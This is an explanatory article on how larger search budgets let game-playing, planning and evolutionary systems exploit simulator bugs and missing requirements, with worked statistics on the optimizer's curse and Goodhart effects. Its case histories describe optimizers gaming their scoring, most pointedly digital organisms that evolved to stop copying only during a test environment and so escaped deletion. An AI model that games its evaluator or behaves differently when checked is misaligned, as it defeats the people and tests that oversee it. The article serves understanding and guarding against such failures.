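# Search budget and the exploitation of simulator flaws in game-playing, planning and evolutionary systems

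## What is a search budget, and what does a search system take on trust?

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by trying many possible answers and keeping the one that scores best. A chess program examines thousands of continuations before each move. A robot's controller simulates several hundred arm movements and carries out the one with the best predicted result. An engineer can run a program overnight to breed many generations of bracket designs. Developers now use the same method with language models, where the model writes many answers and a checking program picks one.

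These systems score their candidates automatically, since no person could look at so many. The score comes from a simulation, a formula or a set of tests that stands in for what the designers want, and this stand-in usually has errors. A system that keeps whatever scores best may therefore keep something that scores well only because of an error. Researchers in evolutionary computing, game playing and robotics have run into this problem. It is difficult largely because a longer search can find better answers but also has more chances to find the errors.

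### The parts of a search system

A search system tries possible answers, called candidates, which are moves, plans or designs depending on the problem. They may come from a list of legal moves, a random number generator or a procedure that alters earlier candidates. An evaluator gives each candidate a score, and a selection rule uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep, where to look next and which one to return at the end. The search budget is the amount of search the system may do before it has to choose, measured in whatever unit suits the method, such as candidates, simulations or generations.

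The evaluator often combines a simulator, which predicts the result of an action, with a scoring rule, which turns that prediction into a number. For a walking robot, a physics engine (a program that calculates how bodies move and collide) predicts where the robot will be after ten seconds, and the scoring rule measures how far that is from the start.

Search depends on simulators because they let a system return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as something that can be queried about any action in any state, in any order. The real world doesn't allow this. A robot that has fallen down the stairs can't go back to the moment before the fall and try a different step. A system therefore uses almost all of a large search budget on simulated events, and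 the real outcome plays no part until the system has chosen.

A candidate's proxy score is the number the evaluator gives it. Its true score is how good it is by the standard the designers cared about, which may be hard to measure or exist only as someone's judgement. Suppose one design has a proxy score of 90 and a true score of 20, while another has a proxy score of 80 and a true score of 78. The system returns the first design and cannot detect the loss, because it has no access to the true scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from people who run evolutionary algorithms, reports that experimenters often overestimate how accurately their measure reflects the success they have in mind.

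### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidates by a process like animal breeding. It needs a way to copy candidates, a way to vary the copies and a scoring rule, called a fitness function. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) began with several hundred creatures made of simulated blocks and tested each on a task such as swimming. The program kept the most successful and copied and combined their virtual genes, adding random mutations. It then tested the offspring in the same way.

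*Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) evolves patterns of tiles from which a generator builds larger layouts. Its algorithm keeps a population of ten patterns. In each generation, it generates a layout from every pattern and computes its fitness. It then holds five tournaments, each of which draws three patterns and makes the fittest a parent. Each parent contributes an unaltered copy and a mutated copy, in which the algorithm may replace one to five tiles at random, bringing the population back to ten. The best pattern of the generation also survives, which is called elitism. Over 100 generations, the algorithm makes about 1,000 evaluations.

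The budget of an evolutionary run is thus the population size times the number of generations. *An Exact Solution Algorithm for the Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (2025), which uses a genetic algorithm as one way to place charging stations for electric cars, gives that product as the upper limit on the number of computationally demanding evaluations. A larger budget can allow a larger population or more generations, but when computing time is fixed, increasing one reduces the other. In *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (2026), every run lasted 15 minutes, and a population ten times larger completed about a tenth as many generations. A larger population tries more variants at once, whereas more generations let small advantages build on one another, including any that come from an error in the evaluator.

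### Monte Carlo tree search

In a board game, the value of a move depends on the replies to it. The possible continuations form a tree, with the current position as its root and a new branch for every legal move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives about 35 available moves in the middle of a chess game and about 200 in Go, so no program can examine the whole tree. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a small part of the tree, one simulation at a time, and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far.

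Each simulation starts at the root and goes down the tree, choosing a move at each position, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position and evaluates it. Early programs did this with a playout, in which both sides make random moves until the game ends in a win or a loss. Others use a value function, which estimates how good a position is and may be a formula written by experts or a neural network. The program then goes back along the same path to the root, adding one to each position's visit count and updating its average with the new result. This step is called backpropagation.

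The choice of moves on the way down has to balance good results against lack of trials. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a rule from the mathematics of slot machines with unknown payouts. They called the resulting method UCT, and it became the most widely used form of MCTS. At each position the program picks the move with the largest value of

w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

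where n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, w is how many of them ended in a win, N is the number of visits to the position where the choice arises, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The fraction w/n is the move's win rate. The square root is large for a move with few visits and shrinks as its visits accumulate.

Plaat works through an example with C = 1. The program has tried each of two moves, a and b, once; a won and b lost. The formula gives 1/1 + √(ln 2 / 1) = 1.83 for a and 0.83 for b, so the next simulation goes through a. If it wins, a has two wins in two visits and a value of 1 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.74, while b rises to 1.05 because the program has not tried it again. If the next two simulations go through a and lose, a drops to 2/4 + √(ln 5 / 4) = 1.13 and b reaches 1.27, so the program tries b a second time.

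The budget here is the number of simulations per move. Plaat gives 1,000 to 10,000 as typical, and *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) cites 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Each simulation normally adds one position, so the budget is also roughly the size of the tree. A larger budget makes the tree both wider and deeper, in proportions that depend on C and on the results so far. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits or, in some versions, the best average result. Plaat prefers visits, because a high win rate may come from only a few simulations.

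### Planning by sampling action sequences

A robot arm has no list of legal moves because its motors accept any value within a range, many times a second, so planners often draw their candidates at random. Lee's lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), describe the simplest version, random shooting. The planner draws a number of sequences of control inputs, runs each through a model from the robot's present state, adds up the predicted costs and selects the sequence with the lowest total. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures the robot's new state and plans again, a routine called model predictive control. The planning horizon is the number of steps in each sequence.

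Random shooting can waste most of its budget on poor sequences. The cross-entropy method, which Lee also covers, draws a batch of sequences, keeps the best, fits a bell curve to them and draws the next batch from that curve. After several rounds, the candidates cluster in a region that the model scores highly. Lee warns that the curve's spread can shrink too early, leaving later candidates nearly identical, and recommends setting a minimum spread to prevent this.

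Papers count the budget of these planners in different ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, count the action sequences that the planner scores each time it plans, which is 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total, regardless of the horizon. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) counts every simulated step instead, so a longer horizon uses more of its base limit of 576 steps per real decision. The number of sequences times the horizon is the better guide to how much computation is used, but that total doesn't show whether the planner scored more sequences or longer ones. The difference matters for reliability, because more sequences give the planner more to choose from, while longer ones make its choice depend on predictions further into the future.

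### Where the errors can be

In chess and Go the simulator is exact because the program applies the game's actual rules. The program still has to estimate the value of positions where the game isn't over. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested these estimates in the chess engine Stockfish 13. They took about 100,000 positions from games of random moves and about 100,000 from games of strong play, and compared the engine's immediate evaluation of each position with the result of a search 20 half-moves deep. An ideal evaluation would score every winning position above every losing one, but Stockfish's scores for the two groups overlapped, particularly in the games of strong play.

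Exact rules give a game program some protection, since a search that reaches the end of a game replaces the estimate with the real result. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that their method settles on the best move if it runs enough simulations. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan cite later work in which the time needed, in the worst case, grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. The proof also concerns the problem as the program simulates it, so it carries over to a robot only as far as the simulator is accurate.

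A hand-written physics engine is only approximately right. Its programmers start from the equations of motion and simplify them for speed, so that time advances in small jumps and rules of thumb handle contact between bodies. These approximations may be adequate for the motions the programmers had in mind, but a search isn't limited to those motions. Lehman and colleagues observe that evolution sometimes amplifies minor flaws in physics simulations.

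When engineers can't write down good equations for a system, they train a model on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) combined a neural network model with random shooting. Such a model tends to be most reliable in situations like those in its data. It also predicts each later state from its own previous prediction, so errors compound along the horizon. Replanning after every action limits this compounding because, as *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) explains, each new plan starts from updated information about the real state. Within any one plan, however, the planner still ranks candidates by the model's predictions, including their errors.

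Besides these errors of estimation and prediction, a fitness function can omit a requirement, which makes the ranking wrong even if every prediction is right. If a designer rewards a walking robot for the distance it covers in ten seconds and forgets about power use, even a search with a perfect simulator will rank a gait that drains the battery in a minute above a slightly slower one that lasts an hour.

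### Exploits and discoveries

An unexpected result needs a closer look. For example, a hypothetical town wants a footbridge over a stream. Its engineers write a program to find the cheapest design that, according to a structural simulator, spans the stream and carries two tonnes.

The winning design has two beams in the same place. The simulator calculates the stress at a joint by dividing by the angle between the beams. Here the angle is zero, so the division fails and the software records the stress as zero. The search has exploited a bug, and the simulator's prediction is false, because the real bridge would collapse under the first person to walk on it.

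The engineers repair the calculation and run the search again. It returns a single steel beam eight centimetres wide. The beam really would carry two tonnes, and no cheaper design would. It meets the specification, which didn't include a minimum width, but it is too narrow to use as a footbridge.

Once the specification includes a width, the search returns a lopsided arch that puts nearly all its weight on the left bank. Nobody in the office had drawn anything like it, and the engineers suspect another fault. They check the figures by hand and test a scale model. They find that the design is sound, because the left bank is rock and the right bank is clay, and that the town can build it.

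Each of these designs had the highest proxy score in its run, so the engineers could not use the score to determine which kind of result they had. They could not rely on their own surprise either, which Lehman and colleagues describe as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. In their collection, Lehman and colleagues therefore separate misspecified fitness functions and software bugs from solutions that were unexpected but valid.

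The overlapping beams and the narrow beam are both exploits in the wide sense, candidates whose high proxy score depends on an error or a gap in the evaluator, but they call for different checks. A better simulator or a load test would expose the overlapping beams. The narrow beam would pass both, and only someone who asked what the bridge was for would reject it. Whether a flaw is a false prediction or a missing requirement can also depend on what the engineers took the simulator to represent. Suppose the simulator has no wind and the search finds a bridge that stands only in still air. The prediction was false if the engineers thought the simulator described the site, but if they knew it tested only loads, the specification lacked a requirement.

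## Why would a larger search find more of the evaluator's errors?

Choosing the highest score favours overestimated candidates, even when the evaluator has no bug and is right on average. A candidate can score well because it is good or because its error happened to be positive, and the top scorer usually benefits from both. Adding candidates makes the overestimate larger, but the candidate the search returns may still improve, and it gets worse only with certain kinds of error.

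### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decision makers who rank options by estimated value and pick the top one. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimate of each contains a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a manager who always picks the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten projects, the average disappointment rises to 1.54, according to results that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

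Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. Call the chosen option A and the truly best option B. The disappointment is A's estimate minus A's true value. Because A's true value is no higher than B's, the disappointment is at least A's estimate minus B's true value. Because A's estimate is no lower than B's, the disappointment is also at least B's estimate minus B's true value, which averages zero.

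The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the manager picks the best one 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), because a faulty simulation had made the disappointments in their original paper too small.

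Errors also matter less when the options share them. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If the errors are always the same, it is too high half the time. A simulator that overestimates every robot's speed by 10 centimetres a second still ranks the robots correctly by speed.

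### The simulation optimization bias

Engineers who tune a robot's controller in simulation meet the same bias. They rarely know the robot's exact friction, mass or motor delay, so they may test each controller in several versions of the simulator with different values for these quantities. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimization bias as

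b = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

where θ is the controller's settings, ξ is the set of physical values in one version of the simulator, and J(θ, ξ) is the controller's score in that version. Ĵₙ(θ) is its average score over n randomly drawn versions, and E means the average over all possible draws. The left-hand term is thus the score that the winning controller can be expected to show in the n versions. The right-hand term is the best score that any controller could average over every possible version.

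Suppose that friction is equally likely to be low or high. Controller A scores 10 on low friction and 0 on high friction, while controller B does the reverse. Each averages 5, so the right-hand term is 5. If an engineer tests both controllers in a single version, one will always score 10, so the bias is 10 − 5 = 5. With two versions, there is a 50% chance that both have the same friction, in which case the winner scores 10. Otherwise, one version has low friction and the other high, and both controllers average 5. The winner's expected score is therefore 7.5, and the bias falls to 2.5. With four versions, the bias is about 1.9.

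Muratore and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that the bias is never negative. Here the inequality means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. In any draw of n versions, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best controller, because the winner has the highest score in that draw. The winner's score averaged over all draws is therefore at least as high as the truly best controller's average, which is the maximum of the averages.

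Their argument that more versions can't increase the bias is similar. Leaving out each of n + 1 versions in turn gives n + 1 smaller sets of n versions. A controller's average over all the versions equals the average of its scores on the smaller sets. If the engineer could choose a different winner for each smaller set, the winners' average score would be at least as high as any single controller's. The winner's expected score with n + 1 versions is therefore no higher than with n, while the right-hand term stays the same.

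They illustrate the bias with a person about to be shot upwards by a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who can adjust the spring to keep the flight low. With 30 random draws of the planet, the calculated flight was on average about 0.91 metres lower than the best any spring setting could achieve.

In these formulas, n is the number of simulator versions, and the search budget is the number of controllers tried. Raising n makes the evaluator more accurate, but trying more controllers gives its remaining errors more chances to affect the choice. The proof also assumes that the real robot resembles a random draw from the same range of versions. If every version models contact wrongly in the same way, averaging a thousand of them doesn't remove the error. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, note that the overestimate is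 worse when the simulator leaves out physical phenomena.

### When a larger budget still helps

Overestimation alone does not necessarily make the choice worse. Suppose each candidate's true score and its error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is their sum, and the search keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score out of N.

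The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100, 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 3.85 for N = 10,000. The proxy score, which is the sum of true score and error, has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected proxy score is √2 times these numbers, or 2.18, 3.55, 4.58 and 5.45. True score and error have the same spread, so on average each makes up half of any given proxy score. The winner's expected true score is therefore 1.09, 1.77, 2.29 and 2.72.

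The overestimate is as large as the true score and grows with it, but every increase in the budget still leads to a better candidate. A designer who knew the two distributions could halve each proxy score, which would remove the overestimate without changing the ranking. Smith and Winkler recommend a similar correction, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation. Their correction can change the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the analyst discounts those more. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good source for the probabilities.

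### One bug in 10,000 candidates

In the same example, suppose one candidate in 10,000, on average, triggers a bug in the simulator and receives a proxy score of 1,000, although its true score is −5. Any search that tries such a candidate will return it, since no ordinary candidate scores anywhere near 1,000.

The chance q that at least one of N candidates triggers the bug is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ. The expected true score of the search's choice is then (1 − q) times its value without the bug, plus q times −5.

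| Candidates (N) | True score without the bug | Chance of finding the bug | True score with the bug | Proxy score with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.60 | 99.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63.2% | −2.16 | 634.1 |

With 10 candidates, the bug hardly matters. Runs that don't return it contribute 1.087 to the average and runs that do subtract 0.005, leaving 1.08. With 100 candidates, the average rises to 1.755 − 0.050, or 1.71, so the larger search is clearly better. With 1,000, it falls to 2.074 − 0.476, or 1.60. Compared with the search of 100, finding better ordinary candidates raises the average by about 0.47, but returning the bug more often lowers it by about 0.58. With 10,000 candidates, nearly two runs in three return the bug, and the average is 1.002 − 3.161, or −2.16. Picking a candidate at random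 would do much better, with an average close to 0.

The best budget in this example is roughly 300 candidates, which gives an expected true score of about 1.8. If only one candidate in a million triggered the bug, the best budget would be around 20,000. In both cases the proxy score rises at every step, so it doesn't show when the search has passed the best budget.

These averages combine two very different results. At N = 1,000, about nine runs in ten return a good candidate, with an average true score of 2.29, and the rest return one with a true score of −5, so an engineer who ran the search only once would probably be pleased with the result.

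### Which errors make the choice worse

The bug does harm because a large error is far more common than an equally large true score. The tail of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Very large values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal.

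Suppose a candidate has a proxy score of 10, which is the sum of its true score and an error. If both are standard normal, a true score of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times more likely than a true score of 0 and an error of 10, because two fairly unusual values are far more common than one extraordinary value. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a probability that falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, the true score of 0 and error of 10 are about 17,000 times more likely than two 5s. A very high proxy score is therefore good evidence of quality when the error is normal, but mostly indicates a large error when the error is heavy-tailed.

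Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for searches that accept only candidates above a threshold and then raise the threshold, which has much the same effect as raising N. If the error is independent of the true score and its tail is light enough, the expected true score of the accepted candidates grows without limit, provided true scores have no upper bound. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true score, the expected true score falls back to the average of all candidates, so the search ends up doing no better than a random choice. In the bug example, the search does worse than random because the bug occurs only in bad candidates. If the buggy candidates had been average, with a true score of 0, the result at N = 10,000 would have been 1.00.

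Even a small error can have this effect if its distribution has a heavy tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a heavy-tailed error whose standard deviation was only 1/256 that of the true scores. As selection became stricter, the expected true score rose, then dropped sharply and eventually returned to its level without selection. From such cases they derived a rough limit on how strict selection can safely be. If proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or about the best of seven candidates. This limit does not apply to normally distributed errors, for which they found that the proxy loses its value extremely slowly.

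El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. One wrong parameter made the evaluator underestimate this drift. Proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the best true score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. Because they ran the simulation at a single budget, it doesn't show where the decline began. It shows that the setting with the highest proxy score can have a very low true score even when the two scores are fairly well correlated overall.

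Independence is a convenient assumption that real evaluators often violate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. For normal distributions, they find that when the proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected true score is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true score (its standard deviation squared), b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse candidates tend to have more positive errors. In the example without the bug, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider cases in which a is larger than b, and there the fraction is always positive. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, however, it is −1/4, and each extra point of proxy score costs a quarter of a point of true score. Light-tailed errors can therefore make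 the choice worse too, if they are large and favour bad candidates.

A larger search can exploit the evaluator's errors even if they don't favour bad candidates on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero for every true score, but the evaluator is noisy for true scores between −1 and 1 and exact everywhere else. A mediocre candidate therefore occasionally gets a huge score, while an excellent one always gets its true score. As the threshold for acceptance rises, almost all the accepted candidates come from the noisy group, where true scores can't exceed 1.

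A larger search can also return worse candidates when the evaluator's errors grow as candidates move away from the cases for which engineers built or tested it. This is a particular problem for simulators learned from data. Suppose 99 candidates in 100 are of a familiar kind, which the evaluator scores exactly, and their true scores are standard normal. The other one in 100 is strange, with a true score of −5 and a normally distributed evaluator error with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. A search of 1,000 candidates includes about ten strange ones, and the best of these has an expected proxy score of −5 + 4 × 1.54, or 1.2. The best familiar candidate has an expected score of 3.2, so the search usually returns a familiar one. A search of 10,000 includes about 100 strange ones, and the best of these has an expected proxy score of −5 + 4 × 2.51, or 5.0. The best familiar candidate has an expected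 score of only 3.9, so the larger search usually returns a candidate worth −5, even though every error is light-tailed and zero on average.

### Why a guided search gets there sooner

The calculations so far assume that the search draws candidates independently. Evolutionary algorithms, the cross-entropy method and Monte Carlo tree search instead use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they can reach a rare bug with far fewer candidates.

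Suppose a bug requires four changes to a design, and a random attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. A search that draws complete designs at random gets all four right about once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose each change raises the proxy score a little by itself, perhaps because the simulator gives a small push to a foot that sinks into the floor. A search that keeps each improvement and then looks for the next needs about ten attempts per change, or about 40 in total. A budget that is safe for random sampling can therefore be far too large for guided search.

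*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) compares random and guided searches for situations in which trained agents fail. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. From random starting poses, it typically fell about once in 110,000 trials. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict falls, using records of earlier, clumsier versions of the agent. When they tested the poses that the network rated most dangerous, they typically found a fall within 33 trials. For an agent that drove a simulated racing car, guidance reduced the typical number of trials needed to find a failure from 1,000 to 5.

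Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, varied the search budget. They used Monte Carlo tree search to look for near-collisions in simulated encounters between two aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system. The score guiding the search included the closest distance between the aircraft, so a miss by 600 feet counted as closer to a collision than a miss by 2,000. They gave tree search and random simulation the same computing time on 100 encounters. As that time increased, tree search found more near-collisions, while random simulation found none at any budget they tried.

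This kind of guidance depends on partial success raising the score. If the four changes have no effect until all of them are present, the guided search may do no better than random sampling. Uesato and colleagues faced this difficulty because each trial either ended in a fall or didn't. They estimate that the cross-entropy method, applied directly to the finished agent, would have needed far more than 300,000 trials, so they trained their network on weaker agents that fell more often.

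### Why a small budget can look safe

A developer who tests a search at a small budget may find no sign of a bug that dominates at a larger one. In the example with one bug in 10,000 candidates, a developer who ran 20 searches of 100 candidates each would have an 82% chance of missing it. If the developer then raised the budget to 10,000 candidates, the next search would have a 63% chance of returning the bug.

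Ruling out a rare failure by random testing takes many trials. Uesato and colleagues point out that being confident that a failure rate is below one in k requires at least k trials. 95% confidence requires about 3k, so the developer would have to check some 30,000 candidates without finding the bug. For the humanoid, random testing would have needed more than 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of observing even one fall, more than the agent's entire training had used. In another experiment, they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After random testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so the test could not rank them.

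Even a long random test is poor evidence about a guided search, because the search may concentrate on candidates that random sampling almost never produces. Kwa and colleagues studied the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, which are trained to evaluate a language model's answers. For one model, the scores of 16,000 sampled answers looked light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used an optimiser to search directly for high-scoring text. It found no very large scores, but they had not searched all possible texts and could not rule out that a stronger optimiser would find some.

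## What flaws have evolutionary systems exploited, and how?

Evolutionary algorithms have often exploited errors in their evaluators, but for decades the people running them mostly shared these cases in person. In 2018 Lehman and colleagues collected 32 accounts of surprising results, many of them previously unpublished. Some involve simulator errors, and others involve incomplete scores or tests.

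### Errors in simulated motion

Sims's first simulator for his virtual creatures used Euler's method, which holds a body's speed and acceleration at their starting values throughout each time step. The method is adequate for slow movements, but its errors grow when a body changes direction quickly. For example, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy. If each bounce lasts about 63 steps, Euler's method adds 1% to the energy at every step, or 170% over 100 steps. If the weight bounces ten times more slowly, the gain over 100 steps is only 1%.

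Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims bred simulated creatures for swimming speed, some twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated numerical integration error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The fitness function correctly measured the speed of this faulty simulated motion. Sims's published system used a more accurate integration method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

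When Sims bred creatures for jumping, some of them exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a particular way. Sims links to a video with outtakes in which creatures scored well by such unexpected means.

Two decades later, in *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells of several materials. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the time step each robot needed. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which received long steps.

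The simulator checked for contact with the ground only once per step, so when steps were long, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells out, which gave the robot extra energy and made it vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. A robot's design determined how accurately the simulator tested it, so selection for speed also favoured designs that were tested poorly. To correct this, the researchers increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated the step.

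In the video game NERO, players train teams of evolving robots and can build walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, robots repeatedly exploited a bug in the commercial game engine by evolving a wiggle that carried them up the walls. The developers had to fix the bug before the game's release.

### Faults in arithmetic and software

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to control a brake for landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable that unwinds from two drums, and the program sets how hard the drums are braked. The program has to stop the aircraft within 335 metres without exceeding limits on the force in the cable, the force on the hook and the deceleration of the pilot.

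Lehman and colleagues report that in early runs in 1997, evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt suspected a mistake, found none in the evolutionary algorithm and then checked the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program got a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft.

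A rough calculation would have exposed the error. An aircraft landing at 100 metres a second needs an average deceleration of about 1.5 times gravity to stop in 335 metres, so it can't stop with no force. In Feldt's published experiment, the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 simulated landings, which suggests that the overflow no longer gave a perfect score. Feldt warns that the evaluator must be free of errors because every evolved program depends on it.

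Feldt also used evolution's tendency to expose weaknesses to learn about the requirements themselves. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he examined 400 evolved brake programs. None exceeded the limit on cable force, so he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. An engineer would want to check the force calculation first, because the overflow had also made forces look low.

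Evolutionary systems can also exploit flaws in an opponent's software. In 1997, students in a course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student evolved a neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by immediately making such a move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

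Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari video games and found an unknown bug in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies. One network completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising until the time limit, reaching nearly a million points, but the next level did not start. The previous record for a computer player was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. They add that the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know of the bug.

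Instead of finishing the level, another Q\*bert network repeatedly waited until an enemy was close and then jumped off the platforms, so that the enemy followed and died too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the network lost a life each time but earned enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later wrote that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. Only the later account describes the network exploiting a fault, since winning back a life with points is within the game's rules.

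### Requirements missing from the score

Sims also bred creatures to move over land, scoring each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements but got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault. A uniform tower that topples without slipping moves its centre sideways by half its height, so a 20-metre tower would average one metre a second over the trial. Sims then had each creature settle to its lowest stable position before the measurement began.

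Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures for jumping and scored them by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that stood still. To stop rewarding these towers, he switched to scoring the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher.

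Like Sims and Krcah, designers of lenses left something they took for granted out of the score. An evolutionary search for lens systems beat two families of designs by a factor of two, although an earlier paper had considered those families probably optimal. Its design met every formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate with a standard geological measure of how well the waves aligned. The best candidates scored very well but were chaotic piles of angular rocks. An expert said nobody with even slight experience of seismic data would accept them. Different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, and the measure did not account for which ones are plausible.

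William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped molecules called buckyballs. Using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms, the search returned a very low-energy arrangement in which all the atoms were at the same point. Lehman and colleagues recount that the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered the case. The physicists repaired the model, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Either correcting the model's energy for atoms at the same point or adding a rule that kept atoms apart would have prevented the first failure.

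### Patterns in the tests

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects in every generation, so a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn from reward and punishment. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat the item after each poisonous one and refuse the item after each safe one, without identifying either. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

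A more elaborate case involved digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. Organisms that performed certain calculations ran faster, so they copied themselves sooner. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the effects of faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

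Ofria tested organisms in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves quickly. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those numbers. The test recorded a copying rate of zero for these organisms and didn't delete them, so they went on to copy quickly in the main environment. This required no foresight, because any fast organism that happened to stop copying during the test survived it.

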